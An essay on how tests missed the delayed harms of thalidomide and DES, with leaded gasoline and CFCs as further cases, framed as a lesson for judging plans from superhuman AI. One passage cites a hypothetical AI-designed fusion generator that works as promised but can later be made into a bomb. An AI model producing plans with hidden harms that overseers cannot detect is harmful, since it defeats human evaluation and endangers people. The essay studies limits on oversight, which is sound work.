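# Delayed harms that outcome tests missed, and what they imply for checking superhuman AI plans

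## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

Four products went into wide use in the twentieth century after early tests gave encouraging results, then did serious harm that those tests had not measured. They were thalidomide, a sedative; diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage; leaded gasoline, a motor fuel with a lead compound added to make engines run smoothly; and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the Society of Toxicology, women who had taken thalidomide gave birth to more than 10,000 children with deformities.

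### Terms

An outcome test judges a product or plan by trying it and recording chosen results over a set period. A thirty-night home trial of a mattress is one example. The chosen results are called endpoints, and for the mattress they might be hours of sleep and stiffness in the morning. In medicine, UNC's *Endpoint*, an entry in a glossary of clinical research, describes an endpoint as a precisely defined variable that represents an outcome of interest and that researchers analyse statistically. Follow-up is the time for which the tester keeps observing the people exposed, in this case thirty nights. If the mattress sags in its second year and ruins the owner's back, the record of thirty good nights is still accurate, but it covers too short a period to show that harm.

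Latency is the time between exposure and the first observable sign of harm. Sunburn shows within hours. For infections, according to *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*, the interval ranges from a few hours for toxic food poisoning to a few decades for some cases of tuberculosis. Epidemiologists often divide the interval further. *Planning and Conducting Clinical Research* separates the time of induction, which runs from sufficient exposure until the disease exists, from the latent period, in which the disease exists but shows no signs. Latency as defined here includes both, because there is nothing to observe in either.

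Recognition delay begins when latency ends, at the first observable harm, and lasts until someone attributes the harm to its cause. Suppose a pipe behind a washing machine begins to leak in March, a damp patch appears in April, and the household blames the weather until a plumber finds the leak in September. The latency was one month and the recognition delay was five. Real records seldom separate the two this clearly. The *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions* gives 1886 as the launch date of the painkiller acetanilide and 1940 as the date of the first reported adverse reaction. We cannot tell from those dates alone how much of the 54 years was latency, how long doctors took to make the connection, and how long they then took to publish it.

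The background rate is how often the same harm occurs without the exposure. Many people wake up stiff on old mattresses, so waking up stiff once on a new one is weak evidence that the new mattress is to blame. The lower the background rate, the easier it is to spot a new cause. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, compared with the roughly 1.5 percent of babies in whom doctors expect some congenital abnormality, according to *The History of Thalidomide*. Jan Vandenbroucke, in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, attributes the discovery to the defect being visually striking and almost unheard of. If the drug had caused the same number of cases of a more common harm, such as miscarriage, doctors might well have taken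 much longer to notice.

### What "no harm was seen" takes for granted

A product usually goes from testing into general use on some form of the argument "no harm was seen, so the product is safe". That wording hides the argument's weak point, which is that the testers looked only for certain effects in certain subjects, for a limited time and under certain conditions.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments, because such a trial has usually shown only a lack of evidence for a difference. In one of their examples, investigators declared two treatments for internal bleeding equally effective after enrolling 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. They advise anyone told that there is "no evidence" of a harm to ask first whether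 there is any information at all. The philosopher of science Jacob Stegenga (2016) goes further in *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, arguing that testers find harms only if they look for them properly, and that using an instrument insensitive to a harm amounts to not looking.

A passed test is good evidence of safety only if the testers chose the right subjects, recorded the right endpoints, followed the subjects for long enough, and tested under conditions that resemble use at full scale. If any of these assumptions fails, the test can miss a harm. The four products are useful to compare because a different assumption was the main one to fail in each case.

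Drug trials commonly leave out old people, pregnant women, and patients who have a second illness or take other medicines. This is partly to protect people at high risk and partly because, as Stegenga points out, similar subjects give less variable data, which makes a benefit easier to detect. As a result, the people most likely to be harmed are missing from the trial but take the drug once it is sold. His running example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug whose manufacturer funded a large trial to disprove the suspicion that it caused heart attacks. The trial had seven criteria for including patients and sixteen for excluding them, and its subjects had heart attacks at a rate about 40 percent below that of comparable diabetics in the wider population. Thalidomide is a starker example because nobody gave it to a pregnant animal before people began taking it.

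Even when a trial includes the right people, its endpoints can miss harms. Many antidepressant trials measured their results with the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire for the severity of depression that has one item on suicide, scored from 0 to 4. Suicidal ideas score 3 and an attempt scores 4. A patient whose occasional passing thoughts of suicide become severe and constant, but who makes no attempt, therefore scores 3 both before and after taking the drug. Other harms are too slight for any single observer to notice. Stegenga imagines a drug that makes each patient two pounds heavier. Neither patient nor doctor could reliably trace so small a change to the drug, but across millions of already overweight users it could do a great deal of damage. Leaded gasoline is an example of this gap, where harm is too small or too widespread to see. Its exhaust spread low doses of lead through whole populations,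 and no parent or family doctor could have picked out the effect on one child.

Trials tend to run only long enough for the benefit to appear, because every further month costs money. Some antidepressant trials lasted only a few weeks. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), prescribed for attention deficit disorder, can stunt children's growth by up to 2 centimetres, but researchers found this only three years into treatment.

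A drug-testing guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), justifies short follow-up on the ground that most adverse reactions first appear within the first few months. It usually lets companies apply for approval of a long-term medicine for a non-life-threatening condition on six months of data, with about 100 patients treated for a full year. That is reasonable, but the guideline also states that knowledge of how reactions relate to the length of treatment is incomplete. If most close observation stops after some months, early reactions will make up most of the record even if many others appear later. DES caused cancers that such follow-up would have missed, because they appeared in the daughters of women who had taken the drug, about two decades afterwards. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* reports that doctors in the United States prescribed it in pregnancy from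 1938 to 1971, continuing after studies in 1953 had shown that it did not prevent miscarriages.

The last assumption, that the test resembles use at full scale, routinely fails in small ways. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs* notes that patients in trials take a medicine under good conditions, so trials leave out misuse, forgotten doses and other everyday errors. The assumption failed in a larger way with CFCs, which caused harm outside the tested system. A careful engineer could check whether the gas burned, whether it poisoned anyone in the room and whether the refrigerator stayed cold. But the damage happened in the ozone layer and came from the combined leakage of a vast number of appliances and spray cans, so observing one refrigerator for a hundred years would have shown nothing wrong.

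Stegenga attributes clinical trials' weakness at finding harm to design choices, which larger and longer trials with better endpoints could in principle correct. That seems right for the first three gaps, though such trials would be expensive. It doesn't help much with the fourth. Testing more refrigerators in the laboratory wouldn't show what happens in the upper atmosphere, because somebody would first have to think of including the atmosphere in the experiment.

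### Delayed, rare, unmeasured, concealed, accepted

Harms can come to light late for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. People often use "delayed" loosely to cover them all.

In the strict sense, a harm is delayed if the same test, with the same subjects and endpoints, would have caught it by running longer. In pharmacology, *Adverse drug reactions* (2000), a classification published in *The Lancet*, lists "delayed" as one of six types of reaction. Aronson and Ferner (2003), in *Joining the DoTS*, propose sorting reactions by dose, time course and the patient's susceptibility, which separates when a harm appears from whom it affects.

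A rare harm may occur on the first day of treatment but in only one patient in 5,000, so detecting it requires more patients rather than more time. According to the European Medicines Agency guideline, about 1,500 people in total are expected to have taken a new long-term medicine before approval, and testing on that scale is not expected to characterise reactions that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000. Watching the same 1,500 people for another ten years would add little information about such rare reactions.

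An unmeasured harm happens to subjects during follow-up, but nobody records it. To a reader, this can look the same as concealment. Stegenga cites a review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals, which found that 27 percent gave no information on severe adverse events. A reader of such a report cannot tell whether the investigators saw no such events, did not look for them, or saw some and left them out.

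A harm is concealed when somebody knows about it and keeps quiet. In October 1959 a German neurologist, R. Voss, diagnosed nerve inflammation in three patients who had taken thalidomide for a year, and he raised the matter with the manufacturer, Grünenthal. The company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice". According to *The History of Thalidomide*, its representatives had been receiving reports of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. Running a longer trial does not prevent this kind of concealment. Concealment can also be routine and legal, as when companies leave their first trials in humans unpublished or bind researchers with gagging clauses.

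An accepted harm is one that people know about and decide to live with. Patients accept hair loss from chemotherapy, for example, because the alternative is worse. Stegenga lists several medicines, including the painkiller celecoxib, that stayed on sale after their harms turned out worse than the trials had suggested, often because regulators still judged that the benefits outweighed the harms. It is less clear whether anyone made such a judgment about acetanilide, which no country withdrew until 1971, 31 years after the first report against it. A warning can be ignored without anyone deciding to accept the harm. In most of the histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, there were early signs of danger but no preventive action followed. The agency classes these cases as "false negatives", which is slightly misleading because people had at least begun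 to detect the danger and failed to act on it.

One harm can be several of these things at once. Suppose a firm tries a new floor varnish in 200 homes for six months and asks the adults about rashes and headaches. The varnish damages the hearing of one in 2,000 toddlers who crawl on it, and the damage takes two years to show. The harm is delayed, rare and unmeasured, and it falls on people the firm never thought to examine. In the third year an ear clinic writes to the firm, which keeps the letter secret, so the harm is now concealed as well. The letter leaks, and the regulator lets the varnish stay on sale for warehouses, accepting the remaining risk to the occasional child who visits one.

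The example also shows why fixing only one flaw in the test can fail to reveal the harm. If the firm extends the trial to three years, it still asks adults about headaches. If it adds hearing tests for toddlers in the same 200 homes, one toddler to a home, it should expect a tenth of a case. If it tests the hearing of 20,000 toddlers but follows them for only six months, it finds nothing. The firm has to make all of these changes to detect the roughly ten cases, and it has little reason to make any of them unless it already suspects that the varnish harms children's hearing.

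The usual label for such disasters, "long-latency", fits some of the four cases better than others. It fits DES very well but hardly fits thalidomide, whose damage to the embryo was plain at birth, within about eight months of the mother's taking the drug. Thalidomide's recognition delay was long, since the first affected child was born in December 1956 and doctors in Germany did not connect the drug with the deformities until November 1961. The label is awkward for leaded gasoline because people breathed in lead every day for years, so there is no single moment of exposure from which to count. Latency is also hard to establish for illnesses with many contributing causes. *In search of induction and latency periods*, following the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, treats it in such illnesses as something researchers cannot observe directly, so they must try a range of plausible values. With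 CFCs the delay was real, but it came from the slow build-up of gas in the atmosphere, and watching the people who handled the product would not have shortened it.

The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares leaded gasoline with an imaginary fusion generator designed by an AI system. The generator runs as promised, but people later discover how to turn it into a bomb. If human experts cannot fully follow why an AI system's plan would work, how much can people learn about its safety from the effects they can observe before they must decide whether to rely on it?

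## Thalidomide and harm to a group that was never tested

Grünenthal's researchers published their first paper on thalidomide in 1956. Mice given the drug moved about less, without the early burst of excitement that other sedatives of the time caused. They could still cling to a slowly turning rod, so the drug had calmed them without making them clumsy. Thalidomide killed no mice, even at oral doses above 5,000 mg per kilogram of body weight. Phenobarbitone, a barbiturate, killed half the mice in a group at 300 mg per kilogram, and glutethimide, another sedative, did so at 600. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate 30 days of thalidomide at 100 to 500 mg per kilogram. The researchers proposed it as a sleeping drug without the suicide risk of its rivals.

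The journal printed a clinical report by a doctor named Jung straight after the animal paper. Jung gave 300 patients 25 to 200 mg of thalidomide three times a day. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, he had no placebo group and did not state how long the treatment lasted. He found nothing wrong in the blood of 20 patients over four weeks, or in the liver function of 20 patients with enlarged livers, but he gave no figures for either. Even a well-run series of 300 patients can rule out only fairly common harms, and only in similar people. Widukind Lenz, the paediatrician who later traced the birth defects to the drug, thought the journal should have rejected both papers.

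The company's head of research, Heinrich Mückter, co-wrote the animal paper with two others. He also received at least one percent of the profits on the company's products, which came to over 1.9 million Deutsche Marks between 1951 and 1961, according to *Before thalidomide*.

### Why the mice survived

A fatal-dose test measures how much of a drug an animal swallows, but the harm depends on how much reaches its blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so past a certain point most of a larger dose would have passed through the gut unabsorbed. Grünenthal's researchers knew about the poor solubility but insisted that the drug was also extremely low in toxicity, and they never measured its level in the animals' blood.

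George Somers was chief pharmacologist at the Distillers Company, which sold thalidomide in Britain and the Commonwealth. Somers (1960), in *Pharmacological properties of thalidomide (α-phthalimido glutarimide), a new sedative hypnotic drug*, confirmed that animals survived massive oral doses, but warned that limited absorption might be the reason. Some months later he tested a finely ground suspension of the drug in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal had just begun selling as safe for children. Finer particles dissolve more readily, and this version was highly toxic to mice.

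Somers's later measurements in rabbits suggest how little of the drug reached the blood. A dose of 150 mg per kilogram produced a peak blood concentration only three times that of people on normal doses. The largest single dose in Jung's series was 200 mg, or about 3.3 mg per kilogram for a person weighing 60 kg. The rabbits therefore swallowed at least 45 times as much per kilogram but reached only three times the concentration.

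Better absorption studies would have disproved the claim that thalidomide was non-toxic, but they would not have revealed the birth defects, which occurred at doses that did the mother no visible harm. Finding the defects required giving the drug to pregnant animals and examining their young.

### The missing pregnancy test

*The History of Thalidomide* states categorically that no pregnant animal received the drug before people did, and DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, also attributes the failure to detect the harm to the lack of any such experiment. Yet some accounts give the impression that thalidomide passed such a test. *New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos* states that before the launch "no teratogenic effects had been observed on mice or rats" ("teratogenic" means causing malformations in an embryo). This is true, but only because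 nobody had looked for them.

J. Botting wrote *The History of Thalidomide* partly to defend animal experiments against their opponents, so his account alone might not be sufficient evidence. But Michael Magazanik, the lawyer leading an Australian class action for thalidomide victims, reached the same conclusion from the company's correspondence (Medical Xpress, 2012). The suppliers' defence is also consistent with that conclusion. They argued that companies did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals in the 1950s. They would surely have produced a test showing no harm in pregnant animals if they had one.

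The defence was weak. In 1954 the pharmacologist F. M. Berger published tests of meprobamate, another sedative. In a 15-month study, he fed it to three groups of rats at different strengths and kept two groups as controls. He mated the animals in the twelfth week and then examined the newborns, which were normal. He also looked for the drug and its breakdown products in urine, which gave him some information about how the body processed it. His study shows that a pharmacologist could think of the mating test and carry it out two years before Grünenthal's paper, though one study doesn't prove that this was common practice, and plenty of firms may have skipped the mating.

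### From the first birth to the withdrawal

The first known victim was born on Christmas Day 1956, almost a year before thalidomide went on sale in Germany as the sedative Contergan. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had taken samples home to his pregnant wife. The girl had no ears, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, and nobody linked this to the drug at the time.

In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist named Weidenbach described a child with phocomelia, a deformity in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing. He found no similar case in the German literature or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. He established only in 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide. In September 1960 two other doctors presented the cases of two children, born on consecutive days in the same small town, to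 a meeting of paediatricians.

Meanwhile, adults were reporting a different harm, nerve damage. Grünenthal had been receiving complaints of it since 1959, while denying any knowledge of them. The complaints kept increasing, and Distillers was receiving them too. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal had to restrict Contergan to prescription.

By that summer German paediatricians knew they had an epidemic of deformities. One of them, Wiedemann, had seen four cases at his clinic in Krefeld between 1950 and 1959, and then 13 in ten months. He and Lenz both suspected some new poison, but Contergan's good reputation helped to hide it. That reputation came partly from the same encouraging early tests that had put thalidomide on the market. When Lenz asked one affected parent about medicines, the parent listed ten but left out Contergan. Some mothers never mentioned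 the drug because they thought of it as a harmless sleeping pill, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

Another paediatrician, H. Weicker, came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. Contergan appeared in five of his 20 case histories, but he dropped the idea because he believed that Americans were taking thalidomide too, and America had no epidemic. His reasoning was sound, but the drug was not on sale there. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, recalled in reminiscences published by the FDA that Weicker had written to American medical centres. One city, Cincinnati, reported some cases, but he discounted them. Merrell, the company seeking to sell thalidomide in the United States, was based in Cincinnati and had been supplying the pills to doctors there for trials. Had Weicker known where the drug was being used, he would have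 recognised those cases as evidence against it. *Was Thalidomide Safe?* attributes the error to Wiedemann, but Kelsey's account is more detailed and names Weicker.

In Sydney, William McBride delivered a baby with phocomelia on 4 May 1961, the first he had seen at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. Two more followed by 8 June, and the case notes showed that the three mothers had taken only one drug, thalidomide. On 13 June, less than six weeks after the first birth, he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor did not think the evidence justified the cost. McBride also warned the Australian representatives of Distillers, but the company recorded receiving his report from them only on 21 November.

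Lenz came to suspect the drug independently. On 11 November a mother told him that she had taken Contergan, and the next day a father in another family said that he suspected it. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, this father had read that the tablets could damage nerves, so publicity about nerve damage helped to expose the birth defects. Weicker rechecked his files, which had grown, and found evidence of the drug in 34 cases. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and wrote the next day to explain his reasons. The company's representatives offered a warning label, but health officials wanted the drug withdrawn. A newspaper broke the story on 26 November, and thalidomide left the German and British markets that month.

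Some experts remained unconvinced, including Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects. In April 1962 he still objected that some women who took thalidomide had normal babies, while some mothers of affected children denied taking it. Many of the women with normal babies had taken it too late in pregnancy to cause the typical deformities, and the mothers who denied taking it could have taken it unknowingly in mixtures that did not name it. On 28 April Somers reported that pregnant rabbits given thalidomide had borne young with shortened front legs. Warkany later said that the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the drug's withdrawal.

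Thalidomide did most of its damage between days 20 and 36 after fertilisation, according to the Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects* (2018). Birth comes at around day 266, so the latency was about 33 to 35 weeks. The recognition delay, from the first affected birth to Lenz's letter, was much longer, at four years and almost eleven months. By then thalidomide had injured about 5,000 children in West Germany alone, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

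Following Jung's patients for another five years would have done little to shorten that delay. A trial that included women in early pregnancy could have shown the harm within nine months, but only by causing terrible birth defects. A trial in rabbits could have shown it in far less time. Once the drug was on sale, doctors lacked a reliable count of birth defects across the country and an accurate record of what each mother had taken.

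### Why Kelsey withheld approval

Kelsey never claimed to have foreseen the deformities, though popular versions of the American story tend to credit her with it. She had joined the FDA in August 1960, and her supervisors gave her thalidomide as an easy case because it was only a sleeping pill. Under the law of the time, a drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she and her colleagues kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

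Kelsey's first objections were to the quality of Merrell's evidence, not to any risk in pregnancy. Merrell's claims were "too glowing" for the evidence, and many of its roughly 30 clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. The FDA's chemist found unresolved problems, and its pharmacologist asked, as Somers had, whether animals were absorbing the drug at all. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, singled out the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, writing that "no other substance can make that claim".

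Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about nerve damage in four patients. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, she wondered what up to nine months might do to a fetus, whose liver and kidneys were too immature to deal with drugs. She had reason to worry, because she had found in wartime research on quinine that fetal rabbits could not break the drug down as adults could. Doctors had also recently learned that some hormones given to prevent miscarriage could masculinise baby girls. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes her memo of 26 September 1961, in which she told Merrell of her concern about "the possible effect on a fetus".

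Merrell's study in pregnant women covered only late pregnancy. Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician, had put his name to a paper declaring thalidomide safe and effective for insomnia in the last three months. He later admitted under oath that Merrell's director of clinical research had written it, and that he had passed on his results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf. Even an honest version of this trial would have missed the limb defects, because a baby's arms and legs form months earlier. Kelsey did not know when limbs form, but she rejected the study, with good reason, because it covered only a short period of use.

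Merrell agreed to print a warning that nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, but would not run a fuller study. The company's representative, Joseph Murray, argued that any problem would already have come to light because so many people were taking the drug. He was relying on Europe's experience much as Weicker had relied on America's.

The news from Germany in November surprised Kelsey. She said her objections were largely theoretical, based on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Withholding approval did not protect everyone, because Merrell had legally sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors. Kelsey recalled 17 affected children in the United States, about half of them born to mothers who had obtained the drug overseas.

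### How a pregnancy test could have passed

If Grünenthal had copied Berger's rat study, thalidomide might still have passed. In rats, the drug kills embryos more often than it deforms them, and the mother's body then reabsorbs the remains. In the two years after the withdrawal, about 20 papers reported smaller litters and traces of reabsorbed embryos in treated rats. An experimenter who checked only whether the newborns looked normal could have recorded a small, healthy litter as a pass.

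Deformed pups can also disappear, because laboratory animals usually give birth at night and eat malformed young. A careful tester therefore delivers the litter by caesarean just before term. Defects in tiny skeletons are also hard to see, and two researchers who stained rat skeletons with a red dye found twice as many defects.

Other experimenters were probably not testing thalidomide at all, because the drug quickly breaks down into 12 inactive products in water even slightly above pH 6. Yet Grünenthal's British patent described it as soluble in strong alkali, which destroys it at once. When one group reported no effect in rabbits, another researcher, Schumacher, repeated their method of dissolving the drug and found that it broke down considerably. The group accepted the correction.

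The choice of species also matters, since mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. Biologists have proposed more than 30 mechanisms for the damage. Some, including the developmental biologist Neil Vargesson, emphasise the destruction of growing blood vessels. Other research focuses on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for disposal. Thalidomide binds to cereblon and changes which proteins it marks. One of the newly marked proteins is SALL4, which embryos need to form limbs, and people who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar deformities. The mouse versions of these proteins differ slightly, so thalidomide does not trigger the same loss of SALL4 in mice.

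*Are animal models predictive for humans?*, a critique of animal testing, argues that even all of today's animal data would not have informed the decision to release thalidomide, because almost any drug can deform the young of some species at some stage, and doctors now warn pregnant women off nearly every medicine that isn't life-saving. This is a fair objection to the idea that rabbits reliably predict effects in people. But this general caution was much weaker in 1957, and companies advertised thalidomide as completely safe until its withdrawal, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Somers produced shortened forelimbs in rabbits at blood levels about three times those of human patients, and later at a fifth of that dose. If Grünenthal had seen such a litter before the launch, it could hardly have gone on calling the drug harmless, even though it would not have known for certain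 that women's babies were at risk.

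## Diethylstilbestrol and harm that appears after follow-up ends

Herbst (2015) writes in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* that the first babies whose mothers had taken DES looked normal when doctors examined them, unlike the children harmed by thalidomide. Herbst was one of the doctors who linked DES to cancer in 1971, when those affected were in their teens and early twenties.

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen, a female sex hormone. The British biochemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made it in 1938. It worked when swallowed and cost about two dollars a gram to produce, compared with three hundred for natural oestrogen, according to Arizona State University. Nobody could patent it, because public money had paid for the research. The FDA approved it in 1941, mainly for women who lacked oestrogen, and in 1947 for preventing miscarriage, according to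 UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018).

### The evidence for prescribing it

Doctors in the 1940s blamed repeated miscarriages mainly on a shortage of hormones, but researchers now think the causes are mostly genetic. In Boston, Olive and George Smith reported that women with troubled pregnancies produced too little of the hormone progesterone and that DES corrected this. Herbst says their measurements were crude and that the chemical tests turned out not to measure progesterone at all.

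In *Diethylstilbestrol in the prevention and treatment of complications of pregnancy* (1948), Olive Watkins Smith analysed reports on 632 women who had taken the drug. Among those treated for bleeding between the sixth and twenty-first weeks, 78 percent carried the baby to 28 weeks. The best figure she could find for women who recovered without treatment was 50 percent. But she had no untreated group of her own, so the gap could have come from differences between the women or in their care.

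The Smiths published a comparison with untreated women in 1949, but George Smith later said he regretted not giving those women a placebo. He also said that they had left out every patient who miscarried before the baby could have survived. This fit the study's aim, which was to test whether DES prevented problems late in pregnancy, but it meant the study could not show whether DES prevented miscarriage.

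Advertisements in medical journals recommended DES with vitamins for "ALL pregnancies" and claimed it worked 96 percent of the time. Individual successes also impressed doctors. Testing Treatments' *Diethylstilboestrol* describes a British obstetrician who prescribed it to a woman after two stillbirths, and her next baby lived.

### The 1953 trial

*Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?* (Dieckmann, 1953) reported a much better test. William Dieckmann and his colleagues at the University of Chicago enrolled women who were 6 to 20 weeks pregnant and assigned them alternately to DES (840 women) or an identical placebo (806 women). The dose followed the Smiths' schedule and totaled 11 or 12 grams over the pregnancy. Alternate assignment is weaker than random assignment because staff can predict which treatment comes next, but the two groups were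 close in age.

The endpoints were miscarriage, premature birth, overdue birth, death of the baby around birth, and toxaemia, a dangerous complication of late pregnancy. DES reduced none of them. Premature babies in the DES group were also neither longer nor more mature than those in the placebo group. When Dieckmann's team presented the findings, Willard Allen of St. Louis said his own study of 350 women had given virtually identical results.

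Herbst points out that the Chicago women were healthy, while the Smiths' patients had a history of bleeding or lost pregnancies. A drug could in principle help only women at high risk. But the trial refuted the advertisers' claim that every pregnant woman should take DES, and the Smiths had no placebo comparison to show that DES helped even their own patients.

One of the Smiths told the same meeting that they were "convinced" DES had saved many babies, according to *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*. Ten years after the trial, the US National Academy of Sciences still rated the drug "possibly effective". Many doctors kept prescribing DES after the controlled trial had correctly shown that it did not work, and prescribing declined only slowly and unevenly. One Wisconsin hospital did not reach its peak use until 1964. Heinonen (1972), in *Diethylstilbestrol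 in Pregnancy*, estimated that 10,000 to 16,000 girls exposed to DES were probably born each year in the United States between 1960 and 1970, which makes at least 100,000 over the decade.

Dieckmann's trial may also have contained evidence of harm. Brackbill and Berendes (1978), in *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol*, reanalysed the published figures and found that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. If they were right, some of the harm occurred during follow-up and affected outcomes that the trial recorded. Dieckmann's team had set out to learn whether DES helped, and the finding that it "did not reduce" miscarriages is equally consistent with a useless drug and a harmful one. Warsh (2023), a historian, writes that the team did not consider DES particularly harmful to the women or their fetuses.

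The reanalysis deserves some caution, because Brackbill and Berendes already knew that DES was dangerous when they began it, and Allen had found no difference in premature labour. Still, Brackbill and Berendes made the strong practical point that evidence of DES causing miscarriages would have been much harder to ignore than evidence of it failing to prevent them.

### How eight patients were enough

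Between 1966 and 1969, Herbst and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw seven patients aged 15 to 22 with vaginal cancer. Six had clear cell adenocarcinoma, a tumour of gland-forming cells. Until 1966 the hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50, according to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered whether it was connected to her daughter's cancer.

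Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer then ran a case-control study, which starts with people who are already ill and looks back for something that sets them apart from people who are not. They added an eighth patient from elsewhere. For each patient, they found four women without the cancer who were born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed the mothers about drugs, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking and X-rays.

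Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 control mothers had, according to *Diethylstilbestrol* (2012), a review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. UChicago Medicine reports that one control mother had taken it, which would barely change the conclusion.

A rough calculation shows why so few patients were enough. Each patient and her four controls make a group of five, and in seven of the eight groups exactly one mother had taken DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, that mother would be the patient's one time in five. She was the patient's mother in all seven groups, which has a probability of (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000. The researchers' statistical test gave a probability below 1 in 100,000.

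This worked only because both the cancer and the drug were uncommon. If DES had slightly raised the rate of a common cancer, most patients' mothers would never have taken it, and interviewing eight of the patients would have revealed nothing. Finding that seven of eight mothers had taken DES would also have been unremarkable if most pregnant women took it.

Doctors gave DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before, so the troubled pregnancies, rather than the drug, could have caused the cancer. The 1971 study did find that the cancer was associated with both bleeding and earlier miscarriage, though less strongly than with DES. A later study of registered cases found no link between the cancer and bleeding in pregnancy, which makes this explanation less likely. A second case-control study in 1971, in New York, found that all five patients and none of the eight controls had been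 exposed to synthetic oestrogens before birth. Late that year, the FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy.

Luck helped too. In a review of births at 12 American hospitals between 1959 and 1965, 1.5 percent of pregnant women at the Boston Lying-In Hospital had taken DES, compared with 0.06 percent at ten of the others. The Boston hospital also gave by far the highest doses. Boston, the Smiths' home city, was therefore an unusually likely place for several cases to turn up together. If the same patients had been scattered across the country, doctors at each hospital might have seen one strange tumour and attached no importance to it.

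The average age at diagnosis was 19. Once cases appeared, recognizing the harm took much less time, roughly five years from the first Boston case to the April 1971 paper, about as long as it took for thalidomide.

### The common harms came to light later

At first people feared that a large share of exposed daughters would develop the cancer, but the risk turned out to be about 1 in 1,000. Because of the cancer, researchers traced and examined the daughters, and they gradually found other harms that were far more common.

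*Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) combined three long-running studies with 4,653 exposed and 1,927 unexposed women. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many women had each problem. The figures for infertility and pregnancy run to age 45. The pregnancy figures cover only women who had been pregnant, except those for premature delivery and stillbirth, which cover only women who had given birth.

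| Harm to daughters | Exposed to DES | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cell cancer of the vagina or cervix | 0.1% | no cases |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Premature delivery | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Miscarriage before 14 weeks | 50.3% | 38.6% |
| Pregnancy loss at 14 to 27 weeks | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (outside the womb) | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Stillbirth | 8.9% | 2.6% |

For every exposed daughter who developed the cancer, roughly 180 had fertility problems that they probably would not have had without DES. But the cancer was much easier to trace to the drug. At national rates, all the exposed women in the study together would have had about 0.1 cases, so even four stood out. Infertility affected almost one in six unexposed women, so a doctor whose patient could not conceive had little reason to ask what her mother had taken 30 years earlier. The daughters also had premature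 births and miscarriages, which DES was supposed to prevent in their mothers.

Even researchers who were looking for these harms did not find them all at once. *Fertility and Outcome of Pregnancy in Women Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Barnes, Colton and colleagues, 1980) compared 618 exposed women with 618 controls and found no difference in how many had become pregnant. Exposed women who did become pregnant had a clearly higher risk of a bad outcome. An earlier, smaller study had found that only 18 percent of exposed women had ever been pregnant, against 33 percent of controls. The 1980 result probably differs from the 2011 figures partly because the studies measured fertility differently. Hoover and colleagues counted a woman as infertile if she had tried for at least a year without conceiving, even if she later succeeded. Many of the women were also still in their twenties in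 1980 and had years of childbearing ahead.

Between 34 and 88 percent of exposed daughters, depending on the study, had vaginal adenosis, in which glandular tissue grows where it normally does not, compared with fewer than 4 percent of unexposed women. Even an abnormality this common and distinctive could go unnoticed, because it is usually harmless and finding it takes a specialised examination that nobody would have given to healthy girls without a reason.

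If Dieckmann's team had followed the babies from their trial for 20 years, they would probably still have missed the cancer, because about 400 exposed daughters were too few to expect even one case. Following the daughters for 30 or 40 years would have given the team a much better chance of finding their problems with pregnancy. Researchers traced many of these daughters starting in 1975, and Hoover and colleagues found broadly the same pattern of harm in them as in the other women.

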